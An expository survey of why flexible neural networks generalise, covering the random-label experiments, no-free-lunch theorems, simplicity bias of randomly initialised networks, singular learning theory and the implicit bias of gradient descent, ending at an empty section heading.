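# Inductive biases and why general-purpose optimisation methods generalise

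## What it means for a flexible method to generalise

Machine learning builds prediction rules from examples. A general-purpose procedure adjusts the numbers inside a flexible formula until its outputs match the examples. Deep neural networks, the formulas behind current image recognisers and language models, are so flexible that a great many settings of those numbers match the examples perfectly but give different predictions for other cases. Training ends at one of these settings, and the resulting rule usually predicts new cases well. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to one solution rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. This follows the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), which counts as bias any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their consistency with the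 training examples.

### Fitting examples and predicting new ones

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, illustrate the basic problem with mangoes at the Groningen market. A buyer has tasted some mangoes and wants to predict from colour and softness, each a number between 0 and 1, whether the next one will be good. One candidate rule computes

$$w_1 \times \text{colour} + w_2 \times \text{softness} + b$$

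and predicts "good" whenever the result is positive. This is a parametrised function. Its form stays the same while the three numbers $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$, its parameters, can vary, and each setting of them draws one straight line between good mangoes and bad. A neural network is a parametrised function too. It passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums like this one, with a simple non-linear step between layers, and its parameters can run into the billions.

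A loss is a number that measures how badly the function's outputs match the correct labels of the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the procedure works out, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly, and then moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

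$\nabla L(w)$ is the list of those slopes and $\eta$ sets the step size. Most networks train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step. Nothing in this procedure is specific to mangoes, and the same procedure trains networks on photographs or text.

The training error is the share of training examples that the finished rule gets wrong. The buyer cares about the true risk, which is the probability that the rule makes a mistake on a new mango from the same source. Nobody can calculate the true risk without knowing the source exactly, so practitioners keep some labelled examples out of training and use the error on those, the test error, as an estimate. The generalisation gap is the true risk minus the training error.

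A small training error is little evidence by itself that a method will generalise. Isola's MIT lecture slides *NN Generalization* (2024) give the example of a filing cabinet that stores every training case with its label. The cabinet has no training error, because it returns the stored label for each case, but it cannot label a new one.

### Counting what a class of rules can fit

Classical statistical learning theory explains a small gap between training and test error by the limited number of rules a method can choose from. Some rules fit the training data by luck and fail on new data. A larger set of candidate rules contains more of these, and each extra training example eliminates some of them. So when there are few candidate rules and many examples, a rule that fits the training data will probably fit new data too.

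Most collections of rules are infinite, so the theory measures their flexibility instead of their size. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a collection is the size of the largest set of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is 3. The Rademacher complexity is the average score of the collection's best-matching rule when the given inputs are labelled by coin flips, where a score of 1 means a perfect match. With VC dimension $d$ and $n$ training examples, the gap between training error and expected error on new examples is, with high probability, no larger than roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$, whatever source the examples come from. This bound is useful only when $n$ is much larger than $d$.

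People were suspicious of large models before this theory existed. Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, recalls a quip that the physicist Enrico Fermi credited to John von Neumann: he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth.

### The random-label experiment

The modern debate started with a simple test in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained several standard networks on it in the usual way. Then they replaced every training label with a random one, so that a picture of a ship might be labelled "frog", and trained the same networks again without retuning anything. The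 small Inception network, the most accurate of them, had about 1.65 million parameters, or 33 for each training image.

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
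| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Surprisingly, the networks memorised 50,000 random labels almost without error, and took only a small constant factor longer than they did to learn the real ones. Their test accuracies under random labels were close to the 10% expected from guessing. They could also fit images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90%. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy. Its test accuracy was 59.80% when it trained on the true labels.

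All of these figures come from runs without explicit regularisers, the standard additions to training that discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large parameters or random cropping of the images. Adding both raised the small Inception's test accuracy on true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but far too small to explain the difference between 86% and chance.

The two small Inception runs show why a class's flexibility cannot by itself explain generalisation. They share the architecture, the images, the number of examples and the optimiser, so any measure of flexibility that depends only on these things takes the same value in both. In the random-label run, the gap between training and test accuracy is about 90 percentage points, so a bound that holds for every source of data has to allow a gap that large. The same bound is therefore too loose to explain the gap of about 14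 points in the true-label run. A network that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to its maximum of 1, and a network that can give $n$ images any labels at all has a VC dimension of at least $n$, which makes $\sqrt{d/n}$ at least 1. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with a single hidden layer and only $2n + k$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ points with $k$ coordinates each.

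Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that gradient descent can reach memorising rules, and not only a small, well-behaved subset of the rules the architecture can represent. If the reachable subset were small in the classical sense, no rule in it would have fit the random labels, and the *training* error would have been high. The training error was close to zero. On real data, gradient descent nevertheless finds a rule that generalises better than the memorising ones.

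These results are consistent with the classical theorems. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a class of limited capacity is necessary for a *guarantee* that covers every possible source of data, but a method can still succeed on particular sources without that guarantee. Networks can also learn something from training on random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained first on randomly labelled images and then on fresh ones carry over properties of the first images, which sometimes help the later training and sometimes hurt it.

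Researchers also dispute how new the experiment's finding was. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) disagrees with the title of the 2016 paper, arguing that deep learning never required rethinking generalisation. He reproduces the CIFAR10 pattern with a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method that also fits noisy labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well. He also argues that bounds based on how far a trained model can be compressed cover such cases. He seems right that the behaviour is not new. But he agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not explain it, and his own account relies on a preference among rules that all fit the data.

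### Why every learner needs a bias

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) examine whether a method could rely on data alone, without any preference. Their example is small enough to check by hand. A bowl of oatmeal has three yes-or-no features, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible bowls. A rule labels each bowl "tasty" or "not tasty", so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules.

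Suppose eight bowls are labelled 000 to 111, and a learner knows whether six of them are tasty (1) or not (0). The four bowls that begin with 0 are not tasty, while 100 and 101 are. There are four ways to fill in the remaining two, 110 and 111, and each gives an intelligible rule that agrees with all six observations. The last two columns give the error on 110 and 111 for a learner that chooses the first rule and for one that chooses the second.

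| If the true rule is | 110 | 111 | Error of betting on "copy the first digit" | Error of betting on "first digit 1 and second 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first digit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 only when the first digit is 1 and the second 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the first digit, except that 111 gives 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Copy the first digit, except that 110 gives 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Average | | | ½ | ½ |

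The other two possible bets also average one half. If all four completions are equally likely, no method of predicting the remaining two from the six observations does better on average than guessing at random.

David Wolpert proved the general version, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in the 1990s. It concerns a learning algorithm's error on inputs outside the training set, averaged over all possible target rules with equal weight. With two labels and every mistake counting the same, this average is one half for every algorithm.

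Its central assumption is the equal weighting. Giving every rule the same probability amounts to labelling each new input by a fresh coin toss, in which case past examples carry no information about future ones. Under that weighting almost every target looks like the random-label version of CIFAR10, and there the networks did indeed score no better than chance. The theorem does not forbid a method that does well on photographs of ships and frogs. It implies that such a method must do correspondingly badly on other targets, and most of those are patternless labellings that nobody will ever want to predict. (Why real data are so unlike a uniform draw is a matter for a later section.)

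Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from the No Free Lunch theorems. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says that he meant the uniform weighting as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a belief about the world. In his analysis, performance is an inner product of two lists, one that describes only the algorithm and one that gives the probability of each target, so an algorithm does well to the extent that the two align. Defending a particular algorithm therefore requires arguing that the real world departs from uniformity in the direction that the algorithm favours, not just that it is non-uniform. Wolpert applies this even to choosing between methods by their accuracy on held-out data, because choosing the *worst* performer does equally well when averaged over all targets.

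Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, since he gives no good reason to weight targets equally, or to assign them probabilities at all. They still accept a weaker claim, that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This is enough to imply that a network's success on real images depends on some preference that happens to suit those images.

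### Restrictions and soft preferences

A restriction bias removes some functions from consideration altogether, whatever the data look like. A convolutional layer, the standard component of image networks, has this kind of bias because it applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. No setting of its parameters would make it detect an edge on the left and ignore the same edge on the right.

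A soft inductive bias ranks solutions and excludes none. Wilson's running example is a polynomial of high degree, $w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2 + \dots$, with the loss

$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the penalty on a coefficient of a given size is 2 units for the first power of $x$ and 32,768 for the fifteenth. If the data lie on a straight line, the good fit with the smallest penalty is close to a straight line, although the model could have fitted the same points with countless other curves. If the data bend, the model can still use the higher powers. On three small one-dimensional problems, Wilson compared a second-degree polynomial, an ordinary fifteenth-degree one and a fifteenth-degree one with a penalty of this kind. The penalised version matched or beat the others at every training set size.

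The polynomial's preference comes from an explicit penalty in the loss. The networks in the table of random-label results had no such penalty but still favoured rules that predict well, so their preference must come from the architecture or the training procedure.

### The shortest program as an ideal

Of the four completions of the oatmeal table, "copy the first digit" looks the most natural, probably because it is the shortest to state. Kolmogorov complexity formalises this kind of shortness. It is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces a given object. No algorithm can compute it in general, though any compressed version of the object gives an upper bound. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used the same idea to define an ideal learner. It considers every program that reproduces the data so far, gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$,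 and predicts by weighted vote, so each additional bit halves a program's influence. If some computable process generates the data, the learner's total expected error stays below a limit that depends on the complexity of that process. The learner is itself uncomputable, and the no-free-lunch theorem still applies to it, because its weights assume that shorter programs are more likely to be right. This assumption also depends on the language. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a different encoding can make a long hypothesis short and a short one long. Changing the language shifts complexities by at most a constant, which hardly matters for a very long stream of data but can easily reverse the ranking of the four oatmeal rules.

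### Good predictions and the structure of a problem

Test error measures how well a network predicts data from the same source as its training data, or "in distribution". Whether a network with low test error has found the structure of the problem is a separate question from why its test error is low, and it needs different evidence. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related distinction between understanding how training produces a model that generalises and understanding what the finished model has learned.

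Suppose all the good mangoes at the market come from one grower, whose variety is browner than the rest. A rule that uses only colour will have low training and test error, so it generalises by every definition in this section. It will fail when the grower switches to a green variety. A complete account of why gradient descent found this rule would explain the low test error, but not whether colour has anything to do with how a mango ripens.

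## The preference built into the architecture

The architecture and gradient descent both shape a trained network, so studying trained networks alone cannot show which of the two favours rules that generalise. Researchers isolate the architecture by setting every parameter at random, without training, and recording which function the network computes. They repeat this many times. If some functions turn up far more often than others, the architecture favours them before any training.

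### Drawing functions at random

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tried this on a very small problem. Their network took seven inputs, each 0 or 1, which makes $2^7 = 128$ input patterns. It output 0 or 1 for each pattern, so a function can be written as a string of 128 binary digits, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$) possible functions. The network had two hidden layers of 40 units and about 2,000 parameters. Each unit was a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. This architecture can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ functions.

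The parameter–function map takes each parameter setting $\theta$ to the function $f_\theta$ that the network computes with it. The map is many-to-one. For example, swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their weights, gives a different $\theta$ that computes the same function. The prior $P(f)$ is the probability that randomly drawn parameters compute $f$, so it measures how much of parameter space maps to $f$.

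Under a uniform prior, every function would have probability $2^{-128}$, about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, and ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. The measured prior looks nothing like this. In samples of up to ten billion networks, the probability of the $r$-th most common function closely followed

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r},$$

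a formula with no adjustable constants. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. If it holds for all $2^{128}$ functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. That figure is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws can reveal only about ten orders of magnitude directly. Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried several distributions for the random parameters, with very little effect on the curve.

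The common functions were all simple, as measured by Lempel-Ziv complexity. This counts the distinct patterns a compression algorithm finds as it reads the 128-digit string, so a string that repeats "01" scores lower than a patternless one. Probability also correlated with other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function.

A general argument from algorithmic information theory suggests why common functions should be simple. Anyone can identify a function by describing the map and then giving the function's position in a list ordered by probability. A function with probability $P$ stands no lower than position $1/P$, so the position takes at most about $\log_2(1/P)$ bits. If the map itself is short to describe, a very probable function must therefore have a short description. In the form that Valle Pérez and colleagues use,

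$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b},$$

where $\tilde{K}$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $f$. This is only an upper limit. It does not prove that a given architecture has a biased prior, and it allows some simple functions to be rare.

The simplest network is the perceptron, a single unit that works like the mango rule. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews a theorem showing that if the perceptron's weighted sum has no constant term and its weights are random, every possible number of 1s in the output string is exactly equally likely. Only one string has no 1s, so with seven inputs it has a probability of about 1 in 128. Strings with sixty-four 1s have the same total probability, but it is split among an enormous number of them.

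### From random networks to trained ones

Bayes' rule turns the prior into a prediction about networks that fit a training set $S$:

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)} \;\propto\; P(S \mid f)\,P(f).$$

The likelihood $P(S \mid f)$ is 1 if $f$ labels every training example correctly and 0 otherwise. The marginal likelihood $P(S)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn network fits the whole training set. The posterior $P(f \mid S)$ is the probability that a randomly drawn network computes $f$, given that it fits the training set. All functions that fit have the same likelihood, so any preference among them comes from the prior.

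Nobody trains networks by drawing parameters at random, so this matters only if gradient training reaches functions with roughly the same probabilities as random drawing does. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on the seven-input problem, with one randomly chosen target function. For each function that fitted the training data, they calculated an approximate posterior probability and compared it with how often two variants of SGD found the function. The probabilities and frequencies agreed closely, with some scatter. The comparison excludes plain SGD because it failed to reach zero training error on this task.

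If the assumption holds, it also gives a guarantee on the error. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples, the expected error $\epsilon$ on new examples satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \;\le\; \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}{n-1}.$$

Unlike the VC dimension, $P(S)$ depends on the labels. As Valle Pérez and colleagues randomised more of the labels, the estimated $P(S)$ fell by many orders of magnitude, and the bound rose along with the measured error.

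The bounds are loose but can still be informative. With 10,000 training images and the ten classes merged into two groups, a convolutional network had an error of 2.3% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against a bound of 13.4%. On CIFAR10, its error was 32.0% and the bound was 48.5%. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, had a CIFAR10 bound of 51.8%, which is worse than guessing between the two groups.

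### Changing the prior and watching the result

The weakness of this evidence is that ReLU networks have almost the same prior however one draws their weights, which makes it difficult to show that the prior, and not some other property of the network, produces the good predictions. In the published version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the prior by replacing the ReLU with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and increasing the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8.

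Increasing this weight scale moves a deep tanh network from an ordered to a chaotic regime. In the ordered regime, different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. In the chaotic regime, even similar inputs drift apart, so a tiny change to the input can flip the output, and random networks compute more complicated functions. The 2023 version of the paper includes a proof that as depth, width and weight scale go to infinity, the outputs for different inputs become independent and the prior becomes exactly uniform.

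Mingard and colleagues used the seven-input problem again, with ten layers of 40 units. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 patterns until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set. Networks with weight scale 1 generalised far better than those with weight scale 8 when the target was simple. The scale-1 networks typically learned functions a little simpler than the target, while the scale-8 networks learned functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets.

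The chaotic networks still had a strong preference for simplicity. By Mingard and colleagues' estimate, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times more probable at scale 8 than the average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each of them has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, the total probability of drawing *some* function of complexity $K$ is proportional to

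$$2^{K} \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely, which is close to what Mingard and colleagues measured at weight scale 1. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a level 100 bits higher is about 1,000 times more likely. So even with a very strong bias towards simple functions, a complex function can be the more likely result because there are so many more of them.

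In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues compared this preference with an outright restriction by discarding every learned function above a set limit of complexity. For a learner with a uniform prior, the error was lowest when the limit matched the target's complexity, and rose steadily as the limit increased beyond that. For the networks with weight scale 1, raising the limit further hardly mattered, because they almost never learned the more complex functions. The preference had much the same effect as a well-chosen limit, but it didn't require knowing the target's complexity beforehand.

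The most demanding test was to predict the outcome of training. If a function gives the wrong answer on a fraction $\epsilon(f)$ of all inputs, its chance of surviving $n$ randomly chosen training examples is about $(1-\epsilon(f))^n$. Averaged over training sets, the posterior is then

$$\langle P(f \mid S)\rangle \;\propto\; P(f)\,(1-\epsilon(f))^n.$$

A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits all 64 examples about 0.12% of the time. It would need a prior about 850 times larger than the correct function's to be an equally likely outcome.

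Calculating this for every function is impossible, so Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity. For each complexity level, they averaged the survival probability over the five functions with the lowest error, multiplied it by the level's measured prior probability, and rescaled the results so that they summed to 1. They then trained networks from 1,000 random starting points and compared the complexities of the learned functions with the prediction.

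The predicted and measured histograms agreed well. They shifted together as the target became more complex, as the training set grew, and as the weight scale changed from 1 to 8. Using one function or fifty at each level, rather than five, made little difference. The agreement is impressive because the prediction uses no information about the optimiser. But the prediction is fairly coarse, since it covers the complexity of the learned function and not which function the network learns. Calculating it also requires knowing the target. The good fit is the only justification for the shortcut of taking a few functions at each level, which has not been derived.

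The weight scale sets both the prior and the point where gradient descent starts. A chaotic network starts training at a complicated function, which might partly explain its poor result. A separate calculation makes this less of a concern. For a squared-error loss, Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process, the older statistical method from Wilson's argument, which random networks approach as they become very wide. This approximate posterior closely matched the results of gradient training on a much smaller network.

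The experiments on real images could test only part of this account. Fully connected tanh networks made more errors on MNIST and CIFAR10 as their weight scale and depth increased, and random networks computed complicated functions more often at larger weight scales. The images have far too many possible labellings to calculate the likelihoods, so the argument for image networks relies on their resemblance to the small model.

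### Keeping only the random networks that fit

Chiang and colleagues (2023) actually carried out the procedure behind the posterior in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. Their "guess and check" method draws parameter vectors at random until one classifies every training example correctly. With small training sets, the networks found this way had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by SGD. The method uses no gradients, so gradients cannot be the reason these networks generalised.

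Guess and check is limited to small scales because it needs $1/P(S)$ guesses on average. If networks labelled examples like coin flips, fitting 16 examples from two classes would take about 65,000 guesses, and fitting 32 would take over four billion. A prior that suits the data helps a great deal, but not nearly enough for a normal training set. The MNIST bound of Valle Pérez and colleagues implies that a random convolutional network fits all 10,000 labels with a probability of roughly $10^{-620}$. That is more than $10^{2000}$ times the probability for coin flips, which is about $10^{-3010}$, but still far too small for guess and check. Large networks and large training sets therefore require a proof instead.

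### A theorem about random networks that fit

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove such a result for ReLU networks with $W$ units in each layer and $D$ layers. Their learner picks parameters uniformly at random from all settings, within fixed limits, that reproduce the $n$ training labels to a small tolerance. It pays no attention to simplicity. Suppose that a much smaller network, with $w$ units per layer and $d$ layers, approximates the true function everywhere. Then with high probability the share of new inputs on which the random network is wrong by more than the tolerance is at most of order

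$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Nobody has to find the small network or know its size.

If the large network has $W = 1000$ and $D = 10$, and the small network has $w = 10$ and $d = 3$, the numerator is 300,000. The large network has about 9 million parameters. Doubling its width would double the numerator but roughly quadruple the parameter count.

The proof compares two volumes in parameter space. One consists of parameter settings that fit the training data but generalise badly. A network with an error of at least $t$ gets all $n$ random examples right with a probability of at most

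$$(1-t)^n \le e^{-tn},$$

so on average the bad settings that survive take up at most a fraction $e^{-tn}$ of the space.

The other volume consists of large networks that behave like the small one. Madhow and Wang build them by copying the small network into the first $w$ units of each layer and adding layers that pass its values along to make up the depth. They give every other unit a strongly negative constant term, so that it always outputs zero. The weights leading out of these units are only multiplied by zero, so they can take any value. In the example, this frees 99% of the weights between each pair of neighbouring layers. The remaining weights only have to stay within narrow intervals.

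There are about $wWD$ of these constrained weights. If each one may vary over a fraction $1/q$ of its full range, the copies take up a fraction of about $q^{-wWD}$ of the space. The bad settings are outnumbered once $e^{-tn}$ is much smaller than $q^{-wWD}$, that is, once

$$t > \frac{w\,W\,D\,\log q}{n}.$$

The factor $d$ in the final bound comes from $\log q$. In a deeper small network, slight changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer, so the permitted intervals must be narrower.

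Buzaglo and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2024 for weights that take only a finite set of values, where copies with exactly the right weights have a positive probability. With continuous weights, any exact value has probability zero, so Madhow and Wang must use intervals and show that the small network tolerates slight changes to its weights.

The omitted factors are large. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range, and a tolerance of 0.01, the theorem's upper limit for $\log q$ is about 72 rather than 3. The numerator is then 7.2 million, before a further constant that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. Classical bounds also have depth and logarithmic factors, so it is reasonable to compare 300,000 with 9 million to see how the bounds grow, but this does not mean that 300,000 examples are enough.

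Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change up to $m$ of the training labels by a limited amount. The small network no longer fits the data, so they add a device to it in the proof. For each corrupted example, the device adds a narrow spike to the output that corrects the value at that point and disappears before the next example. The combined network fits all the labels, wrong ones included, and is still fairly small, so the same counting argument works. The bound becomes roughly

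$$\frac{W(wD + m)\,d}{n}.$$

The random network need not contain such spikes. The device only shows that enough settings fit the data and still agree with the truth almost everywhere.

If a constant fraction $\rho$ of the labels is wrong, the guarantee is very weak because the bound includes a term of order $W\rho$. In a network 1,000 units wide with 1% of the labels wrong, this term is about 10, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. In practice, networks tolerate much more label noise than this.

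### Trading fit against volume

The results so far compare solutions that all fit the training data. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, also covers solutions that fit unequally well. It gives each region of parameter space a free energy, and a Bayesian posterior concentrates where the free energy is lowest. For a region around a solution with average loss $L$ on $n$ examples, this is approximately

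$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ describes how quickly the volume of parameter settings with a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks as $\varepsilon$ falls. The volume is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$. If a model has two parameters $a$ and $b$ and the loss is $a^2 + b^2$, the settings with a loss below $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. This is half the number of parameters, as is usual for classical statistical models. If only the sum of the parameters matters, the loss is $(a+b)^2$ and the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$. A neural network's parameters can change in many directions without affecting its function, as the free weights in Madhow and Wang's copies can, so its $\lambda$ can be far below half its parameter count.

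The formula implies that the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose one solution has a loss that is 0.001 lower than another's but a $\lambda$ that is 50 higher. It has the lower free energy only if

$$0.001\,n > 50 \log n,$$

which requires more than roughly 670,000 examples. With 100,000 examples, its better fit is worth 100 units and its smaller volume costs about 576, so the posterior favours the cruder solution. With a million examples, the better fit is worth 1,000 and the cost is only about 691.

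This defines simplicity by volume rather than description length, and it explains why a Bayesian learner would make finer distinctions only when they improve the fit to the data enough to outweigh the added complexity. But the formula is an approximation for large $n$, and it describes a posterior, so it does not show that gradient descent finds the region with the lowest free energy.

### Which architectures, and which simple functions

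Not all neural networks prefer simple functions. *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) examined untrained networks built from different components and found that the preference depends on such things as ReLU units, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the values in a layer). Architectures built from other components can favour almost any level of complexity. This fits the tanh experiments, where changing the weight scale alone weakened the preference. The usual choices in deep learning happen to favour simplicity, perhaps because practitioners kept the components that worked.

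The preference also does not cover every function that looks simple. The 2023 version of Mingard and colleagues' paper includes tests on a smaller problem with five inputs, where a function is a string of 32 digits. One target repeats "0011" eight times, so it copies the fourth input. A network with weight scale 1 learned it well from 16 examples. Another target repeats "1001" eight times, so it gives 1 exactly when the last two inputs agree. The two strings are about equally simple when measured with a compression algorithm. Yet the second function never appeared in $10^8$ random networks, and trained networks generalised less well on it than on the first.

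The parity function, which depends on whether the number of 1s in the input is even or odd, was harder still. It takes only a few words to state, but the trained networks did worse than chance on patterns they had not seen. "Biased towards simple functions" therefore means biased towards functions that are simple for that architecture, and parity is not one of them, even though a person would call it simple.

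Researchers do not agree on how to measure simplicity in large networks. Description length is hard to calculate for a trained network, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, point out that many popular measures change when the same function is written with different parameters. They propose following the network's output along straight lines between data points and measuring the degree of polynomial needed to match it. For an image network trained on CIFAR10 in 27 different ways, this measure tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than the parameters' norm or the sharpness of the minimum. This is evidence that smoother functions are associated with better generalisation, but because it comes from trained networks, it does not separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser.

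The largest gap in the argument is between random sampling and training. Madhow and Wang accept that their learning rule is unrealistic, and the direct comparisons with gradient training come from small problems. Mingard and colleagues accordingly try to explain only why flexible networks generalise at all, not the further improvements that come from tuning. They suggest that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds. Madhow and Wang also cite experiments by Peleg and Hein (2024) in which making a network wider helped SGD but did not help randomly sampled networks that fit the same data.

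## The preference added by the optimiser

Random sampling gives every parameter setting that fits the data the same chance. Gradient descent instead follows a path whose end depends on the starting point, the step size and the update rule. The resulting preference among equally good fits, which no term in the loss specifies, is the implicit bias of the optimiser.

### Why gradient descent finds the smallest solution

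Suppose a linear model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the only training example has input $(1,2)$ and target 5. The model fits this example perfectly whenever $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$. The weights $(w_1, w_2) = (1,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(5,0)$ all fit it, but they predict 1, 3 and 5 for the new input $(1,0)$.

With the squared loss $\tfrac12(w\cdot x - 5)^2$, the gradient is $(w\cdot x - 5)\,x$, which is always a multiple of $(1,2)$. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ can therefore only reach multiples of $(1,2)$, and the only one that fits is $(1,2)$. With a step size of 0.1, the weights go through $(0.5, 1)$, $(0.75, 1.5)$ and $(0.875, 1.75)$, halving the remaining error each time.

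The argument is the same for many examples. The gradient is

$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_i (w\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i,$$

so weights that start at zero always remain a weighted sum of the training inputs, or in their span. Let $w^*$ be the perfect fit that gradient descent reaches and $w'$ any other perfect fit. The two agree on every training input, so their difference $v = w' - w^*$ is perpendicular to every $x_i$, and hence to $w^*$. By Pythagoras,

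$$\|w'\|^2 = \|w^*\|^2 + \|v\|^2,$$

which makes $w^*$ the perfect fit with the smallest norm. In the example, $(5,0) = (1,2) + (4,-2)$, and the squared lengths are $25 = 5 + 20$.

Using random batches doesn't change this result, because the gradient on a batch is also a weighted sum of training inputs. The starting point does, because gradient descent never changes the part of $w$ perpendicular to the data. For example, a run that starts at $(2,-1)$ ends at $(3,1)$. The update rule also matters. Sign descent, a simplified form of the widely used optimiser Adam, changes every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of each slope to choose the direction. Starting from zero, it moves along $(1,1)$ and stops at $(\tfrac53,\tfrac53)$, which also fits the data perfectly but predicts $\tfrac53$ for the new input.

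### Maximum margin

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the model's output with its sign flipped for examples of the negative class, so $m$ is positive when the answer is correct. The loss gets closer to zero as $m$ grows but never reaches it, so once every example is correct, gradient descent keeps lowering the loss by increasing the size of the weights without limit. The direction of the weights still converges, and for a linear classifier without a constant term, the direction alone determines which class it predicts.

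Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for linear classifiers and data that a linear boundary can separate, this direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from its nearest training example. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also cites an extension to homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without constant terms. Multiplying all the parameters of a homogeneous network by one factor multiplies its output by a fixed power of that factor.

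The convergence is extremely slow, as a small example shows. Suppose there are two training examples which, after the sign flip, are $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$. For confident predictions the logistic loss is almost equal to $e^{-m}$, so take the total loss to be $e^{-w_1} + e^{-2w_2}$. With very small steps from zero, the weights after training time $t$ are

$$w_1 = \ln(1+t), \qquad w_2 = \tfrac12\ln(1+4t).$$

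The maximum-margin direction has $w_2/w_1 = 0.5$. The actual ratio is 0.65 at $t = 100$, when the loss is about 0.012. It falls to 0.55 at $t = 10^6$ and 0.525 at $t = 10^{12}$, because the error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$. A real training run stops long before the limit, so the theorem is more useful for predicting which way the ratio will move than what it will be when training stops.

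### Strong patterns before weak ones

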